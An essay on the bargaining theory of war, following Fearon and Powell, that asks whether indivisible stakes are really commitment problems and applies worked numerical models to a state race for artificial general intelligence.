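# Whether indivisible stakes in an AI race reduce to commitment problems

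## War as failed bargaining, and where indivisible stakes come in

The bargaining theory of war explains why states fight over things they could have settled by agreement. Fighting kills people and destroys property, which leaves less to share, so some settlement made beforehand should have left both sides better off. Explaining a war therefore requires finding what prevented such a settlement. One candidate is an indivisible stake, such as a throne, which only one claimant can have. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether indivisibility causes wars in its own right. Their disagreement now bears on the rivalry between states to build advanced AI, which many people describe as a prize that goes entirely to whoever builds it first.

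Older accounts treated a motive as a complete explanation of a war, such as Germany's desire for status and empire or a dictator's desire for territory and prestige. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how this approach ran into trouble when scholars began to count all the pairs of states that could have fought, instead of only those that did. They found that war is rare even between states with real conflicts of interest. Such a conflict is necessary for war but not sufficient. Lake and Wan judge that bargaining theory has now displaced the older view in both research and widely used textbooks.

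Much of the theory's present form comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Many historians had thought it enough to explain a war by showing that a leader could reasonably judge it worth the losses. Fearon replied that both sides would still have done better to reach the same final outcome without fighting, so the puzzle remains even for wars that leaders wanted. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops a state from using force, but not why a state would choose to fight when a less destructive bargain is available. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle.

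### The bargaining range

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two parties who may keep $100 if they can agree how to split it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each party $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither will accept less than $30, so neither can get more than $70 by agreement. Both parties prefer any split between those limits to war. The range between the limits is $40, which equals the combined cost of fighting.

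In the general version, states A and B divide a stake worth 1, with A getting a share x and B getting 1 − x. Let p be the probability that A would win a war in which the winner takes the whole stake, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to each state. A's expected return from war is then p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. A prefers a settlement to war if x > p − cA, and B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, or equivalently x < p + cB. The bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war, therefore runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is cA + cB, which is positive whenever war costs anything.

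In the $100 example, p is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.2, so the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If A grew stronger and p rose to 0.7, the range would run from 0.5 to 0.9. A would get a better deal, but the range would be just as wide. On this account, power determines who gets more in a settlement but has no direct effect on whether the two sides fight.

The cost terms express each state's cost of war as a fraction of what the stake is worth to that state. Two states with little to win from each other therefore have high costs even if neither expects much damage. When the stake is very valuable, the same destruction counts for less, and the bargaining range shrinks.

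Fearon needed three assumptions to guarantee that a bargain exists. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither state prefers an even chance of getting the whole stake or nothing to getting half for certain. Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. States that dislike such gambles have a bargaining range even if war costs nothing. Third, the stake is perfectly divisible, so some feasible settlement always falls inside the range.

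### Three explanations of war

If a bargain always exists under these conditions, a war between rational states needs some further cause. Fearon proposes three.

Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not. In the $100 example, if each party is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Each party also has a reason to misrepresent its strength or resolve, because a party that seems stronger gets a better deal. Without that incentive, the parties could correct their mistakes by telling each other the facts. In 1904 Russia's leaders thought their army could almost certainly beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese announcements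 about this, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat it.

A commitment problem can arise even when both sides have full information. Both prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it, and no authority can enforce it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise of peace. States can face this problem when striking first brings a large advantage, when one of them is about to become much stronger, or when the thing in dispute would itself strengthen whoever gets it.

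Indivisibility is the remaining explanation. It applies, in Powell's wording, when the pie can be "cut up" in only a few ways and none of them satisfies every party, so at least one state prefers to fight. Fearon offers abortion in domestic politics and the succession to the Spanish throne as possible cases, but says neither is wholly convincing. He thought the explanation logically sound but much less plausible than the other two, and in the article's abstract he counts "essentially just two mechanisms". Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, include indivisible resources among five sources of bargaining failure. They also list private information and commitment problems, and they add leaders whose interests differ from those of their people, and disputes among many parties in which some coalition can block every possible agreement.

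### A prize that nobody can split

The $100 example shows how indivisibility is supposed to cause war. Suppose the money is replaced with a single object that is worth $100 to each party but worthless in pieces. Everything else stays the same, including complete information, so each side knows the other's strength, costs and aims. Only two settlements remain, since either A or B must get the whole object. The party that would get nothing fights instead, because war is worth $30 to it. A settlement worth between $30 and $70 to each side would still keep the peace, but both available settlements give one party $0 and the other $100. The parties therefore go to war, even though both know it will cost them a combined $40.

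This does not happen with every indivisible object. A prefers war to nothing only if p − cA is greater than zero, and B only if 1 − p − cB is. If each side's cost of war rises from $20 to $60, war is worth −$10 to each, so either would rather go without the object than fight for it. If the cost stays at $20 but A has a 90% chance of winning, war is worth $10 − $20 = −$10 to B, so B gives way. Indivisibility is dangerous when the rivals are roughly equal in strength and the prize is large relative to the cost of fighting. Fearon likewise writes that such wars require small costs and bad luck.

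### What else people call indivisible

Some things come only in whole units. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, a review in the University of Chicago Law Review, gives the example of pets, since nobody can own 0.57 of a dog. But people also call other kinds of dispute "indivisible", and these respond to different remedies.

One is the zero-sum dispute, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The original $100 is such a dispute, and it can be divided to the cent. Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, finds the confusion in disputes over where to put hazardous waste. Several communities could each take some of the waste, or one could take all of it and receive a hospital from the others. But the choice looks all-or-nothing to each community because it reasons that a dump that is not in someone else's backyard must be in its own. When researchers polled Austrians about such a siting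 dispute, 93 percent thought some form of compensation was appropriate.

Other things can be divided but lose much of their value when they are. "Half a bridge is of no use at all," according to the publisher's description of *Slices and Lumps* (Fennell 2019). Young thinks this is what people usually mean by indivisible, and gives Jerusalem as an example. A wall could split the city down the middle, but the city would lose much of what makes it worth having.

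A stake of this sort can produce the same deadlock as a single object. Suppose the value of a share of the $100 prize is proportional to the square of the share, so half the prize is worth only $25. War still offers an even chance of the whole prize at a cost of $20, so it is still worth $30. Each party would need about 55 percent of the prize to prefer peace, and they cannot both have that. But this deadlock is easier to break. If the cost of war rises to $30, war is worth only $20, and both parties would prefer an even split. They can also leave the stake whole and divide the rights to use it. Young, for example, imagines Jerusalem as a city-state under a council of its religious and ethnic groups, with neighbourhoods running their own services and everyone free to visit the holy sites.

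In the last case, each side values the stake only for having more of it than the other. Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, argues that people care strongly about relative status, apart from any safety or wealth it brings. Such rivals can still have something to bargain over. Suppose each party in the $100 example values only its lead, meaning its own share of the $100 minus the other's, and still counts the $20 that war would cost it as a loss. An even split is worth $0 to each. War offers equal chances of +$100 and −$100 at a cost of $20, so it is worth −$20. Both parties therefore prefer any split that gives each between $40 and $60 to fighting, a range half as wide as before. The range disappears if the parties care only about rank and a tie is worth nothing to either, because only one of them can be first, however they divide the money.

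### Fearon's ways round indivisibility

Fearon doubted that the stakes in international disputes are often indivisible by nature. Most disputes involve many issues, which allows many possible settlements. Where an issue itself allows only two outcomes, states can still create intermediate settlements.

A can take the single object and pay B for it. Any sum between $30 and $70 leaves both better off than a war would, which restores the original bargaining range with money in place of shares. A state can also concede something in another dispute. Young describes how Egypt recovered the Sinai from Israel in return for diplomatic recognition and other concessions. Fearon's examples are sales of territory. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

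These examples show that states have sold land, but not that a sale is always possible. McKinley's idea did not lead to a sale, and the war with Spain followed. In the Louisiana purchase, threats of force in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon keener to sell. That fits the theory well enough, because the terms of a peaceful deal are supposed to reflect what each side could expect from fighting.

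States can also use a lottery to decide who gets an indivisible object. A fair coin toss has an expected value of $50 for each party, compared with $30 for war. Fearon notes that Mafia families have apparently avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

The parties can also take turns. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. In principle, rival princes could have alternated on it, a year at a time or in some other proportion. Fearon acknowledges that the idea doubtless occurred to no one, and that alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no Spanish government could have made the scheme work. Rotation has worked for lesser offices. After the Second World War, the four powers occupying Vienna governed the centre of the city through a council and rotated its chairmanship.

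Fearon thinks that when a stake seems indivisible, the obstacle to dividing it usually lies in domestic politics. Two people could take turns on a throne in alternate years if subjects and courts would put up with it. Princes in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries bought, sold and partitioned territory freely. Their successors found this much harder, though the land was just as divisible, because nationalism had made the loss of a province a danger to the government that agreed to it. Fearon would therefore have the historian look for whatever is stopping the leaders from making an intermediate deal.

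Many scholars have followed Fearon in this. *Issue Indivisibility*, from the teaching site Game Theory 101, treats indivisibility as an explanation of war in theory but not in practice, because states can make side payments. Lake and Wan report the same scepticism, except about attachments to territory that rest on religious or nationalist belief. Powell went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate explanation even in theory, arguing that the real problem is always commitment.

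### The race to AGI

In an AI race between states, two or more governments, usually the United States and China in current discussion, compete to have more capable AI than their rivals and to have it sooner. The prize most people have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. They call the race winner-take-all because they expect whoever comes first to get nearly all the value. The usual reasoning is that AGI could do AI research, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. The leading state could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position.

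If this is right, a state about to come second is like the party offered nothing. It would get almost nothing from peace, and would compare that with its chances in a fight, which might begin with sabotage of the rival's data centres. The size of the prize also makes war more likely, because costs in Fearon's model are relative to the stake. When the stake is permanent dominance over the world, a state may accept a good deal of destruction short of nuclear war.

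But "winner-take-all" describes who gets the value if nobody makes a deal, and the winner might still be able to share it. A lottery jackpot goes to one ticket, for example, but the holder can split the money. AGI may be divisible in the same way, or it may lose most of its worth when shared, or states may want it mainly for the lead it gives them. If payments, shared access or a random draw could divide it, each state would still have to judge whether the other would keep to the arrangement once one of them had AGI.

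## Why indivisibility is said to be a commitment problem

Fearon proposed lotteries as a practical way round an indivisible stake. Powell argued that if two states would both prefer a lottery to war, then indivisibility does not close the bargaining range. They fight because neither can trust the other to accept the result. He concluded that rational states fight for two kinds of reason, private information and commitment problems, and that indivisibility belongs under the second. If this claim (the reduction, for short) is right, binding promises would prevent wars over indivisible stakes even if nobody found a way to share them.

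Powell took up indivisibility while looking for causes of war that do not depend on ignorance. Private information explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other's strength and resolve well. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Private information is also an odd explanation for the war that began in 1939. In the months before it, British leaders became less willing to satisfy Hitler as they became surer of his aims. An indivisible stake looks like the kind of cause Powell was after, since it seems to lead to war even under complete information.

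### A lottery without the destruction

Powell's proof starts from two states, A and B, that want the same territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, that is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for B. Fearon gave each state a separate cost of war, but here the fighting damages the territory, so only the winner bears the loss.

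If one side must get the whole territory, the other prefers to fight, as in the $100 example. But Powell points out that war also gives the whole territory to one side, to A 60 percent of the time and to B 40 percent, and destroys a fifth of its value. The states could instead hold a random draw with the same odds, which Powell calls the costless lottery. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both prefer it to war.

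The odds of the draw can differ from those of the war. A will accept any chance above 48 percent and B any chance above 32 percent, so A's chance can be anywhere between 48 and 68 percent. This is a bargaining range over probabilities instead of shares, and its width is 0.2, the fraction that war would destroy.

The argument extends beyond a single battle to any costly process G that settles the dispute, such as several rounds of offers followed by a blockade and then a war. Under complete information, both sides can work out the probability pA that G ends in A's favour and the probability pB that it ends in B's. Let dA be the average fraction of the value lost when A wins, and dB the average fraction lost when B wins. G is then worth pA(1 − dA) to A and pB(1 − dB) to B. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth pA to A and pB to B, which is more for both whenever dA and dB are above zero.

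For example, suppose A wins 60 percent of the time. Half of its victories are quick and destroy 10 percent of the value, and the other half are slow and destroy 50 percent. The average loss dA is then 30 percent, so G is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to A, compared with 0.6 for the draw.

Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute can avoid the expense of a trial by letting an arbitrator decide. Both gain as long as each has roughly the same chance of winning as it would in court. But if the loser can ignore the award or go to court anyway, the firms gain little from arbitration.

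The same reasoning covers states that like risk, which Fearon had excluded to guarantee a bargaining range. Suppose two equally strong states value a share of the prize at the square of its size, so that half of it for certain is worth only 0.25. War still destroys a fifth of the prize, which leaves the winner with 0.8² = 0.64. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 to each state, and no division gives both that much. But a fair lottery for the undamaged prize is worth 0.5 to each, so both would rather gamble that way than fight. Powell credits this point to Fearon, who raised it in correspondence.

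Powell treats large first-strike advantages the same way. Agreements that both sides prefer to war still exist, but each side could do better by breaking them with a surprise attack.

### After the draw

Whichever state loses the draw gets nothing, whereas by fighting A would get 0.48 and B would get 0.32. The loser will therefore go to war unless it has some further reason to respect the result. Both states can see this beforehand, so neither can credibly promise to accept defeat, and the draw doesn't prevent war. Firms can rely on a court to enforce an arbitrator's award, but states have no such court.

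A division of the territory would not break down in this way. If A held 60 percent of the land and B held 40 percent, B would lose by attacking, because war is worth only 0.32 to it. While the balance of power stays the same, neither side has to trust the other, since each already holds more than it could expect to win by fighting. A draw for a whole object can't achieve this, because it always leaves one side with nothing.

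Indivisibility therefore matters even in Powell's own example. The states would keep the peace if they could divide the territory, even without enforcement, or if someone could enforce the draw. Powell is right that indivisibility alone does not produce war, but in this example the inability to commit does not produce it alone either. Which of the two should be called the cause depends partly on which one people could do something about.

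A draw avoids the destruction of war, but part of that destruction makes it harder for the loser to contest the result. In Powell's model, war eliminates the losing state, so nobody remains to challenge it. The loser of a draw is still armed and has the same chance of winning a war as before. Most real wars end well short of elimination, but they usually leave the defeated army less able to fight again.

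### Whether both sides would want the draw

The proof that both sides prefer the draw assumes, among other things, that they agree on the odds, which Powell builds into his definition of complete information. A small disagreement doesn't change the result. If each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each values war at 0.48, and both still prefer an even draw. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each values war at 0.56, and no draw can give both sides more than a 56 percent chance. Both can prefer some draw to war only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 1/(1 − d), which is 1.25 in this example.

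The same limit applies to shares of a divisible stake. Disagreement about the odds can therefore cause a war, but it does not make indivisibility a separate cause. Fearon lists three sources of such disagreement. Leaders' emotional commitments may bias their estimates, analysts may reach different conclusions because war is complex, or one side may have information that the other lacks. On a strict definition of rationality, he counts only the last as a rationalist explanation. But disagreement due to complexity would be hard to avoid in a dispute over AGI. No state has fought a war in which either side had AGI, so two competent military staffs could study the same facts and still disagree about who would win.

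Powell also assumes that a state cares only about who gets the stake and how much of it survives. If so, losing the stake in a lottery is no worse than losing it in a war. Many people would disagree. Jon Elster, in his Tanner Lectures on deciding by lot, remarks that most people see the practice as a curiosity. He knew of only one sustained and systematic study of it, Thomas Gataker's, published in 1619.

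If the governments dislike gambling enough, no draw will be acceptable to both. Suppose each counts leaving the matter to chance as a loss of k, whatever the result. To prefer a draw to war, A now needs a chance of winning it above 0.48 + k, and B needs one above 0.32 + k. Both can be satisfied only if k is below 0.1, or a tenth of the territory's value. In general, the limit is half of what war would destroy, so Powell's assumption is most likely to hold where war would be most destructive.

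Finally, the two sides must have a way to draw lots. This is physically easy, and it only has to cost less than the war would. It is harder to know whether domestic politics, which Fearon saw as the usual obstacle to intermediate settlements, would prevent a government from taking part.

A defender of the reduction could reply by stretching the idea of a commitment problem a long way, to include a government whose public would not let it honour the result. Powell describes a similar case in which factions inside a state cannot bind themselves to a division of what the state has, and this leads to war with another state. The two states would not fight if each acted as a single person.

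### Whether the label explains anything

No authority enforces agreements between states, so almost any war could count as a failure of commitment. Powell himself warns that "commitment problem" could become a "catch-all label", so he looks for a few mechanisms that each explain many wars.

Powell shows that a large and rapid power shift, meaning a change in what each side could win by fighting, can cause each of Fearon's three commitment problems: first-strike advantages, rising rivals and stakes that strengthen their owner.

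This is a good answer for those three problems, but it does not cover indivisibility. In the example of the draw, power never shifts, since B has a 40 percent chance of winning a war both before and after the draw. B fights because it lost the draw and has nothing left to protect.

*Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd 2020) gives another example of a commitment problem in which power stays constant. It begins with the Sri Lankan Civil War, which the Tamil Tigers eventually lost after governing their own territory, with courts and a bank, for more than two decades. A side that expects to lose may still fight to hold on to something until the war ends.

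In the model, each side holds a fixed share of the stake during the war, and the winner then takes all of it. The two sides also differ in how much they care about the future. Suppose A would hold only 20 percent of the stake during the war but has an 80 percent chance of winning it all at the end. Fighting costs each side 0.1 per period. A is patient and gives 90 percent of the weight to what happens after the war, while B gives it only 50 percent. The average value of war per period is then:

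- for A, 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.1) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73
- for B, 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

These add up to 1.18, so no permanent division can give both sides what they expect from fighting, even though the stake is perfectly divisible.

A better deal exists. B could keep 80 percent of the stake for as long as the war would have lasted, and 20 percent after that. This is worth 0.74 to A and 0.5 to B. But when the handover date arrives, B can get 0.45 by fighting to keep its larger share and only 0.2 by honoring the deal. A expects this and refuses the deal. The problem disappears if the two sides are equally patient, or if war would end at once or never end.

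Spaniel and colleagues see a close connection with indivisibility. A weighted coin toss would settle a dispute over an indivisible stake, and a fixed handover date would settle the dispute they study, but in neither case can the states trust each other to go through with it. Their result supports Powell's view that disputes without a power shift can still be commitment problems. It also means that "commitment problem" covers mechanisms that need different remedies. Slowing a rival's growth might avert a preventive war, but it would not help two claimants to a throne if their relative strength is not changing. Spaniel and colleagues therefore warn against giving policymakers the same advice for every war.

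Powell's count of two explanations also depends on how he treats coordination failures, another possibility that Fearon raised in correspondence. In the stag hunt, a standard example from game theory, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but each will leave to chase a hare if he expects the other to leave. Similarly, two states might attack only because each expects the other to. Neither state lacks information about the other's strength or aims, and neither would gain by breaking the peace if the other kept it.

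Powell discusses this in a footnote and calls it a weak explanation at best, because it needs a theory of why the states end up in the worse of two stable outcomes. That demand is reasonable, but it does not show that such wars cannot happen. His list of two explanations therefore reflects his judgment about which are useful, and some scholars and teachers still use a longer list. Jackson and Morelli kept indivisible resources on theirs three years after his article. Slides for a spring 2023 course on MIT OpenCourseWare list indivisible goods as one of three rationalist causes of war, alongside uncertainty and shifting power.

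### How people make a stake indivisible

Other scholars think indivisibility is more common and more important than Fearon believed. They look at how people think and speak about territory, which may matter more than whether anyone could physically divide it.

Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that negotiations between a state and an ethnic minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over the land it occupies and the state views that land as indivisible. War is less likely if only one condition holds and very unlikely if neither does. Toft tests the theory with a statistical analysis and a comparison of Tatarstan, which reached an agreement with Moscow, and Chechnya, which went to war with it. Toft also concludes that ethnic groups are rational, so the theory does not depend on fanaticism.

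On the web page *holy places*, Ron Hassner similarly argues that religious sites are especially prone to conflict because religious and political leaders both value them but cannot divide them. His cases include the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where a failure to reach a settlement led to clashes in 2000, and Ayodhya in India, where competing Hindu and Muslim claims led to the destruction of a mosque in 1992. He also discusses more successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979. Powell cites another of Hassner's arguments, that when a territorial dispute drags on, people come to see the territory as indivisible.

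In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Stacie Goddard argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how leaders justify their claims to it. Leaders choose their justifications for political advantage, but the choice has unintended effects. Some justifications build ties between the two sides and let each recognise the other's claims as legitimate, while others appeal to one audience, alienate another and lock the leaders into incompatible positions. For example, a leader who wins support by calling a province the nation's ancestral heart will find it hard to sell the province later.

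Goddard calls indivisible territory "a social construct" in a summary, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), of her later book. Her examples of places that now seem indivisible include Taiwan, Jerusalem, Northern Ireland and Kashmir. If people made these places indivisible, they may also be able to change that. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* makes a similar but more optimistic case, using evolutionary and cognitive research on religion.

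Powell's proof assumes that nobody can divide the territory, so it doesn't depend on the source of the indivisibility. It would fail, however, if the beliefs that prevent division also made people reject every payment or lottery.

### Offers of money for sacred values

Psychologists have tested how people respond to offers of money for something they hold sacred. A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for material benefits, however large. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

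All the participants opposed compromise on these issues, but only some treated them as sacred. Among the settlers, 46 percent said it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel, no matter how great the benefit to the Jewish people. Among the students, 54 percent took this absolute position on both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, as did about 80 percent of the refugees on the right of return.

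The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version, the participant's side would make a painful concession in return for peace. The second version added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. In one experiment, settlers considered a deal in which Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank and take in no refugees. The material benefit was $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the symbolic version, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which added nothing material because Israel would not be taking in refugees anyway.

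When the deal included extra money or another material benefit, participants who did not treat the issue as sacred were less outraged and less supportive of violent opposition to the deal, as bargaining theory would predict. Those who did treat it as sacred were more outraged and more supportive of violence. This happened in the experiments with students and settlers, and refugees who held the issue sacred responded the same way. In one of these experiments, the added benefit was $1,000 a year for ten years, paid by Israel to each Palestinian family in return for giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem.

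Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. They roughly halved the odds that students would express intense anger and disgust at the deal, and the odds that refugees would say they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three quarters.

These results are hard to explain by distrust alone. Because the researchers assigned the deals at random, people in each group should have distrusted the other side about equally. Extra money should then have made the deal more attractive, or at worst made no difference. Symbolic concessions also reduced opposition without seeming to make people more confident that the deal would be carried out. But some participants may have seen the money as a sign that something was wrong with the deal. The researchers also tested only one payment size for each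 deal, so the experiments cannot show whether a much larger payment would have worked.

These reactions can also arise over issues that had no religious significance at first. Atran reports, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), that offers backfired over one such issue, Iran's right to nuclear capability. A national technology programme can apparently become a sacred value, which matters if governments start to present AGI as part of their country's destiny.

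### Powell's reply

In a brief reply to Toft, Hassner and Goddard, Powell agrees that states may bargain harder over some kinds of issue than others, and thinks the reasons are worth studying. But he denies that this explains war. He argues that even if a stake is physically indivisible, both sides could expect more from drawing lots for it than from fighting over it, so the obstacle must be that they cannot commit to accepting the result.

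This answers the claim that war follows simply because a territory cannot be divided, but not the objection that people would reject the draw itself. A believer who would not sell a holy site might find it just as offensive to stake the site on a coin toss, which would make k very large in the earlier arithmetic. The two sides would then fight even if a perfectly reliable court would enforce the result, so their problem would not be one of commitment. The war would also not be inefficient by their own standards, since there would be no peaceful settlement that both preferred to fighting.

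Such people may not be common enough to cause wars. None of the peace deals that Ginges and colleagues described included a draw, and the participants were ordinary citizens and students with no power to accept or reject a treaty. *Reframing Sacred Values* adds interviews with leaders to compare their responses with the public's. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) reports that both leaders and populations reject deals over sacred values even when they are certain of the other side's intentions or have guarantees from a third party. If that holds outside interviews and surveys, it is direct evidence against the reduction, because guarantees should solve a commitment problem.

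Atran's historical evidence is less decisive. In May 1940 the British cabinet refused to negotiate with Germany, although the military outlook was bleak and Hitler was offering Britain better terms than France. Atran acknowledges that distrust of Hitler's promises could explain this, but asks why France settled when Britain did not. He thinks the British had a stronger shared identity and will to resist. But Britain also had the Channel and a navy, and most of its army was about to escape from Dunkirk, while France was losing the war on its own soil. The two countries would have had reason to choose differently even if they distrusted Hitler equally and cared only about the outcome.

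More recent survey evidence suggests that many people will make trade-offs over the same issues. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in spring 2022, before the war in Gaza. They combined eight issues, including settlements, access to holy sites and the status of Jerusalem, into 256 possible peace deals. Each participant ranked eight of these and then placed the status quo among them. From the rankings, they estimated that both societies on average preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo.

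The method assumes that people are willing to trade one issue against another, which people with sacred values say they will not do. An average can also hide a minority who would reject all 55 deals, and a determined minority may be able to wreck a settlement. Still, the results make it doubtful that a dispute is beyond bargaining just because many people on both sides call part of it sacred.

Symbolic concessions also leave some room for bargaining. An apology or an act of recognition can serve as a kind of side payment where money would cause offence, and the other side receives it as soon as it is made. But the two sides must still agree on who goes first. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, who in 2006 wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before any talks about the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel as a Jewish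 state before making a deal.

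## When the prize is itself a source of power

The lottery argument assumes that states want the stake but that holding it would not make them stronger. The Golan Heights, one of Powell's examples, are valuable as land, but they also give whoever holds them an advantage in the next war. AGI would probably be a stake of this kind, since a state that had it could expect better weapons and faster economic growth to pay for them.

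Settlements reflect what each side could get by fighting, so a state that gains a source of power can demand new terms on everything it has already agreed to, including borders, trade and whatever it promised in return for the prize. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its odds are still good, which political scientists call preventive war.

### The most a rising state can promise

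Powell calculates how much a state that is about to grow stronger can offer its rival to keep the peace. Suppose A and B divide a stream of benefits worth 1 every year, forever. Both care less about later years than about this one, so a benefit next year counts for δ (the discount factor) times as much as the same benefit now. The whole stream is then worth V = 1/(1 − δ).

Either state can fight for the whole stream instead. As before, p is A's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys, so war is worth WA = p(1 − d)V to A and WB = (1 − p)(1 − d)V to B. Next year A's chance of winning will rise to p′, making war worth WA′ = p′(1 − d)V to A.

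To prevent a war this year, A must offer B at least WB. It can hand over all of this year's benefits, which are worth 1. But from next year on, it cannot credibly promise to keep less than WA′ for itself, because it could always get that much by fighting. At most V − WA′ is left for B, and B discounts this by δ because it is a year away. The most that A can credibly promise is therefore:

1 + δ(V − WA′)

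B fights if WB is greater than this. Because 1 + δV equals V, the same condition can also take this form:

δWA′ − WA > V − (WA + WB)

The left side of the inequality is the power shift, measured as the extra value to A of being able to fight next year instead of now. The right side is the surplus that peace would save, which is the whole stream minus what the two states would get from war. Bargaining fails when the power shift is larger than the surplus.

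The speed of the shift matters because A can hand over only one year's benefits before it becomes stronger. Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, notes that anything that lets A hand over more at the start, such as borrowing or foreign aid, makes the problem easier to solve.

### A worked example

As an illustration, let δ be 0.9, so that the stream is worth 10. War destroys a fifth of it, and each state has an even chance of winning this year. Fighting now is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to each state.

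Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 95 percent next year. War would then be worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6 to A, so A can credibly promise B at most 2.4 from then on. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16 to B. B attacks now because it expects 4 from doing so.

If A's chance of winning will rise only to 70 percent, war next year would be worth 5.6 to A. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 to B, more than the 4 that B would get by fighting, so a deal holds. If A's chance will rise above about 83 percent, waiting is worth less than 4 to B and the deal fails.

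The surplus in both cases is 10 − 8 = 2. The power shift is 0.9 × 7.6 − 4 = 2.84 if A's chance rises to 95 percent, and 0.9 × 5.6 − 4 = 1.04 if it rises to 70 percent.

Both states would do better with a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, than with the war, worth 4 to each. But a year later, A could get 7.6 by fighting and still only 5 by keeping its half. B knows this, so A's promise of an even split does not stop B from attacking.

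The 4.96 that B could get by waiting is a maximum. It assumes that next year A settles for exactly what it would get from war and leaves the rest to B, which happens in Powell's version of the game because the declining state makes all the offers. If A makes them, it can hold B to what B could get by fighting, which is 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4. Waiting is then worth only 3.16 to B, so B attacks even though A's chance of winning will rise no higher than 70 percent. The turning point falls from 83 percent to 58 percent. Peace is therefore possible but not guaranteed when the power shift is smaller than the surplus. A state with AGI might well make the offers, in which case the lower turning point would apply.

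The example also assumes that war stays equally destructive. When A's chance is 95 percent, it can credibly leave B 24 percent of each year's benefits. Only 4 of those percentage points reflect B's prospects in a war, and the other 20 are what A saves by not fighting. If A's new power allowed it to win without destroying anything, it could credibly leave B only 5 percent, and waiting would be worth just 1.45 to B. A technology that makes conquest less destructive therefore reduces what the victor can credibly promise, even if it hardly changes who would win.

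First-strike advantages fit the same condition. Suppose a state's chance of winning is f higher than usual if it attacks first and f lower if its rival does. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which can lower its own chance of winning by 2f. Powell shows that if both states are patient enough, they fight when 2f(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2) and the states are otherwise equal, they fight when striking first gives a state more than a 62.5 percent chance of winning.

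Powell doubts that power often shifts by more than the surplus. States can usually offset part of a shift by moving resources from civilian to military use. But this is expensive, and the expense can become a reason for war. In another of Powell's models, both states must pay every year for the forces that deter an attack, and a victorious state could stop paying. If both are very patient, at least one prefers war when their combined military spending exceeds what war would destroy.

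With the numbers above, the two states would have to spend more than a fifth of their combined resources on their armed forces, far more than great powers normally spend in peacetime. Even so, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

### Small concessions and sudden jumps

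In the worked example, A grows stronger whatever the two states agree. When the stake is the source of power, how they divide it determines how strong each becomes. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that the states need not fight, even though every concession weakens the state that makes it and invites another demand.

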